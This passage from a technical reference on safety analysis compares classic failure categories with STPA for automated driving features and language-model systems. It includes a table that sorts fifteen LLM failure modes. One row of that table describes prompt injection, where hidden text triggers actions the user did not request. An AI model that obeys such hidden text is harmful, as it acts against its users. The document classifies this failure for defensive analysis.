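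The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an accident in which a crew relied on automation. A Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

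Sometimes the categories capture the start of such a sequence. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the car offers to steer on a road where it should not, which is an unintended function. The offer prompts the driver to let go. But when trust builds over months of correct readings, there is no bad output to record.

The best way to fit over-reliance into the categories is to treat the driver as part of the system, with the function "notice and correct a wrong limit". Over-reliance is then a loss of that function. The entry is awkward, because a driver who trusts a reading that is right 998 times in 1,000 is not being unreasonable, and engineers cannot repair the driver. The analyst should still include it, because several rows of the worksheet depend on an attentive driver to contain missed or wrong limits, and over-reliance weakens that safeguard in all of them.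 If drivers stop watching, the controllability of a false 80 in a 30 zone goes from C2 to C3, and its rating goes from C to D.

### Models without a fixed function

A carmaker that installs a general-purpose language model as a voice assistant might intend it to adjust the heating and find petrol stations. Drivers will also ask it about chest pains, contracts and the noise from the back axle.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the usual analysis does not work well for large neural networks. Engineers can analyse a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but they cannot divide a large neural network into parts like that. The network's behaviour may also change with new releases or further training, and the network may meet its objective in ways its designers never anticipated.

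If an analyst defines the function as "answer any request helpfully and safely", the categories produce the entries "gives no answer", "gives an unwanted answer", "gives a poor answer" and "answers late". These are all valid, but the analyst cannot tell from them what to fix, and cannot set a tolerance or a deadline without a list of the requests.

Wisakanto and colleagues start from the model instead. Assessors review its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). They then trace how each might lead to harm and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. For the voice assistant, "can send messages from the driver's phone" is a more useful starting point than "answers helpfully". But a list of capabilities can also be incomplete, and someone still has to think of the harm.

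The categories fit a particular use of a general model, but not the model as a whole. Feakins and colleagues could identify refusals and delays in a voice-controlled car because a command to stop has a required response. The most practical approach is to restrict what the model can do in the car and analyse each permitted action as a function.

### Sorting fifteen failures of language-model systems

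Vinay's taxonomy lists fifteen failure modes in systems built around language models, drawn from earlier studies. Sorting them tests the categories on failures that somebody else chose. The sorting below is this reference's own, not Vinay's, and is based on the output that the rest of the system or the user receives, as in the earlier worksheet rows.

| Failure mode | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
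| Hallucination | Unintended function | The model supplies a "fact" that nothing supports |
| Self-contradiction | None | Either statement may be acceptable alone |
| Planning collapse and looping | Loss of function, delayed response or unintended function | The task never ends, ends late or includes a repeated action |
| Overconfidence | Degraded performance | Confidence falls below its required quality, if it counts as an output |
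| Ignored task constraints | Degraded performance or unintended function | The format is wrong, or the model pursues a different goal |
| Ambiguous prompt | Unintended function | The model answers a question that the user did not mean |
| Prompt injection | Unintended function | Hidden text triggers an action that the user did not request |
| Lost context | Loss of function or unintended function | The model omits something it was told to do, or does something it was told not to |
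| Unfamiliar domain | Degraded performance | Answers become shallow or irrelevant |
| Conflicting instructions | None | No output would satisfy both instructions |
| Invalid tool call | Loss of function or unintended function | The tool rejects the call, or acts on wrong values |
| External tool failure | Loss of function, delayed response or degraded performance | The model's call is correct, so this belongs in the tool's rows |
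| Agents lose shared memory | Loss of function | The memory no longer supplies what the agents need |
| Broken business rule | None | The output follows its instructions, which omit the rule |
| Cost cutting | Degraded performance | A weaker model or a shorter context lowers accuracy |

Seven modes each fit only one category, five fit several and three fit none. No mode fits delayed response alone, perhaps because most of the taxonomy concerns the content of answers.

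The three failure modes do not fit the categories because nobody has written the requirements they violate. Once the specification includes those requirements, every failure mode fits a category. If the specification requires the model to stay consistent throughout a conversation, a contradiction is degraded performance. If it requires the model to ask which of two instructions takes priority, failing to ask is a loss of function. If it includes the business rule, breaking that rule is an unintended function.

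A failure can be classified only if somebody has first thought of the requirement it violates. One analyst also did the sorting, and another might reasonably file an ambiguous prompt under loss of function, since the model should have asked a question and did not. The count does not measure how often each failure happens.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

Many of these gaps concern how parts of a system work together. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is meant for such cases. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a computer, a person or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. Inadequate control can cause an accident even if every component meets its requirements.

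The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its leg sensors and software both behaved as designed. The sensors were supposed to report touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Some engineers expected this signal, but nobody put it in the software requirements, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

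STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out why each one might happen.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways a control action can be unsafe. The examples come from the handbook's analysis of an aircraft's automatic brakes.

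| Way of being unsafe | Brake example | Closest failure category |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking after landing | Loss of function |
| Provided | Braking during a normal take-off, or too little braking after landing | Unintended function; degraded performance for too little |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Delayed response; unintended function if early |
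| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | No exact match |

These resemble the old categories closely. Only duration is new, and the AIAG and VDA handbook's partial and intermittent functions cover some of that.

The larger additions are the context and the wider choice of controllers. Every entry must state when the action is unsafe, so an analyst cannot write "brakes are applied" and move on. Applied to the car, STPA gives entries such as these:

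| Controller | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Cruise control | Accelerates to a correctly read limit of 80 when the road is icy |
| Cruise control | Keeps to a limit of 50 long after the roadworks end, with fast traffic behind |
| Driver | Does not override the cruise control when the limit is wrong |
| Engineering team | Releases an update before anybody has checked its confidence values |

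The icy road and the trusting driver now fit naturally into the analysis, but shared errors do not, because none of the four prompts would lead an analyst to check whether two networks learned from the same photographs. The team would have to discover this in the fourth step, when it works out why both networks were wrong.

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is plausible for types of action, since a controller either acts or does not, and an action can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But it does not extend to contexts, because the number of possible contexts is unlimited, and a team that applies all four types can still overlook one, such as ice.

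The handbook, written by the method's developers, also says that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, with much less effort. It refers readers to workshop presentations for the details. But *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products with machine learning, calls the method labour-intensive and says that it needs experts.

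### STPA on learned components

Published applications show that STPA is usable on learned components, but most have to change its second step. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that only two modelled development as well as operation, and none modelled the inside of the network. The paper's version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for development and for the network's internals. When applied to a network trained to brake in emergencies, it listed entries such as an incomplete reward function, which an analysis of the moving car alone would miss.

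DeepSTPA's developers rated the hazards from ordinary STPA as partial and those from their own method as comprehensive, but gave no counts. To describe development errors, they also had to add the subcategories "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the same guide words that HILLS had added to HAZOP.

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended STPA in much the same way for a motorway driving system. It reports that an analysis covering only operation would have missed most of the unsafe control actions it lists. However, the listed examples were chosen to illustrate the method's broader coverage, so they are weak evidence of the proportion in the full set.

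A more basic difficulty is that analysts may be unable to draw a control structure inside a network that controls a machine directly, because its decisions are spread across its weights. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a simulated drone that learned by trial and error to deliver packages in a forest. They divided its mission into phases instead: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The method then calls for tests of each phase under disturbances such as wind of up to 40 miles per hour, sensor noise and delayed data.

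The unsafe actions described are inputs of the wrong size, mistimed actions, missing actions and actions in the wrong context. An analyst using the old worksheet could have classified nearly all of them as degraded performance, delayed response, loss of function or unintended function.

STPA seems to add more when the system includes people and procedures. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three systems, including an early warning of sepsis in premature babies and a text-to-image model, and found that its steps needed few adaptations. The analysis connected each harm to the people who could prevent it and included hazards that build up from several minor problems. Having four people try an early draft of the paper's guide helped with its wording but does not show that the method finds more hazards.

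*Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives the clearest examples. Its STPA of a language-model tool for safety analysis found that the tool might not log a call to the model, might attribute two documents to different model versions, or might email a report while validation errors were unresolved. Sending the report before anybody has dealt with the errors is a hazard even if every sentence in it is correct.

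None of these applications had separate teams analyse the same network, one with STPA and one with the older categories. The argument that STPA is better for neural networks therefore relies on worked examples. It is a good argument for interactions and human behaviour, but there is little evidence that STPA finds more hazards in the network's own outputs.

### The reply that the categories are only prompts

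A defender of the old categories could fairly object that none of this refutes them. HAZOP teams use guide words to start a discussion, and the AIAG and VDA handbook does not present its seven failure modes as a complete list. The word "late" is useful if it leads an engineer to think of an icy road, whichever category the engineer records that hazard under. Smith and colleagues likewise offer their own modes as a guide to systematic thinking.

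This answers most of the complaints about sorting hazards into categories. Whether a contradiction is classed as degraded performance or something else matters little, as long as somebody records it. The same answer applies to STPA, whose four types of unsafe control action are also prompts.

The argument that the four categories are only prompts is less convincing for hazards that come from accurate outputs and over-reliance. An incomplete list of prompts can still help a team find hazards of every kind, but these four all direct attention to deviations. Asking what happens if the limit is missing, wrong, inaccurate or late will not lead a team to consider the hazards of a correct limit. Engineers also sometimes treat the worksheet as a final judgment, as when they leave a component out of the safety analysis because it is rated QM.

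The easiest fix is to add a fifth question for every function, asking how somebody could still get hurt if the output is correct and on time. For the sign reader, the answers include ice, stopped cars beyond the sign, and a driver who has not looked at the road for ten minutes.
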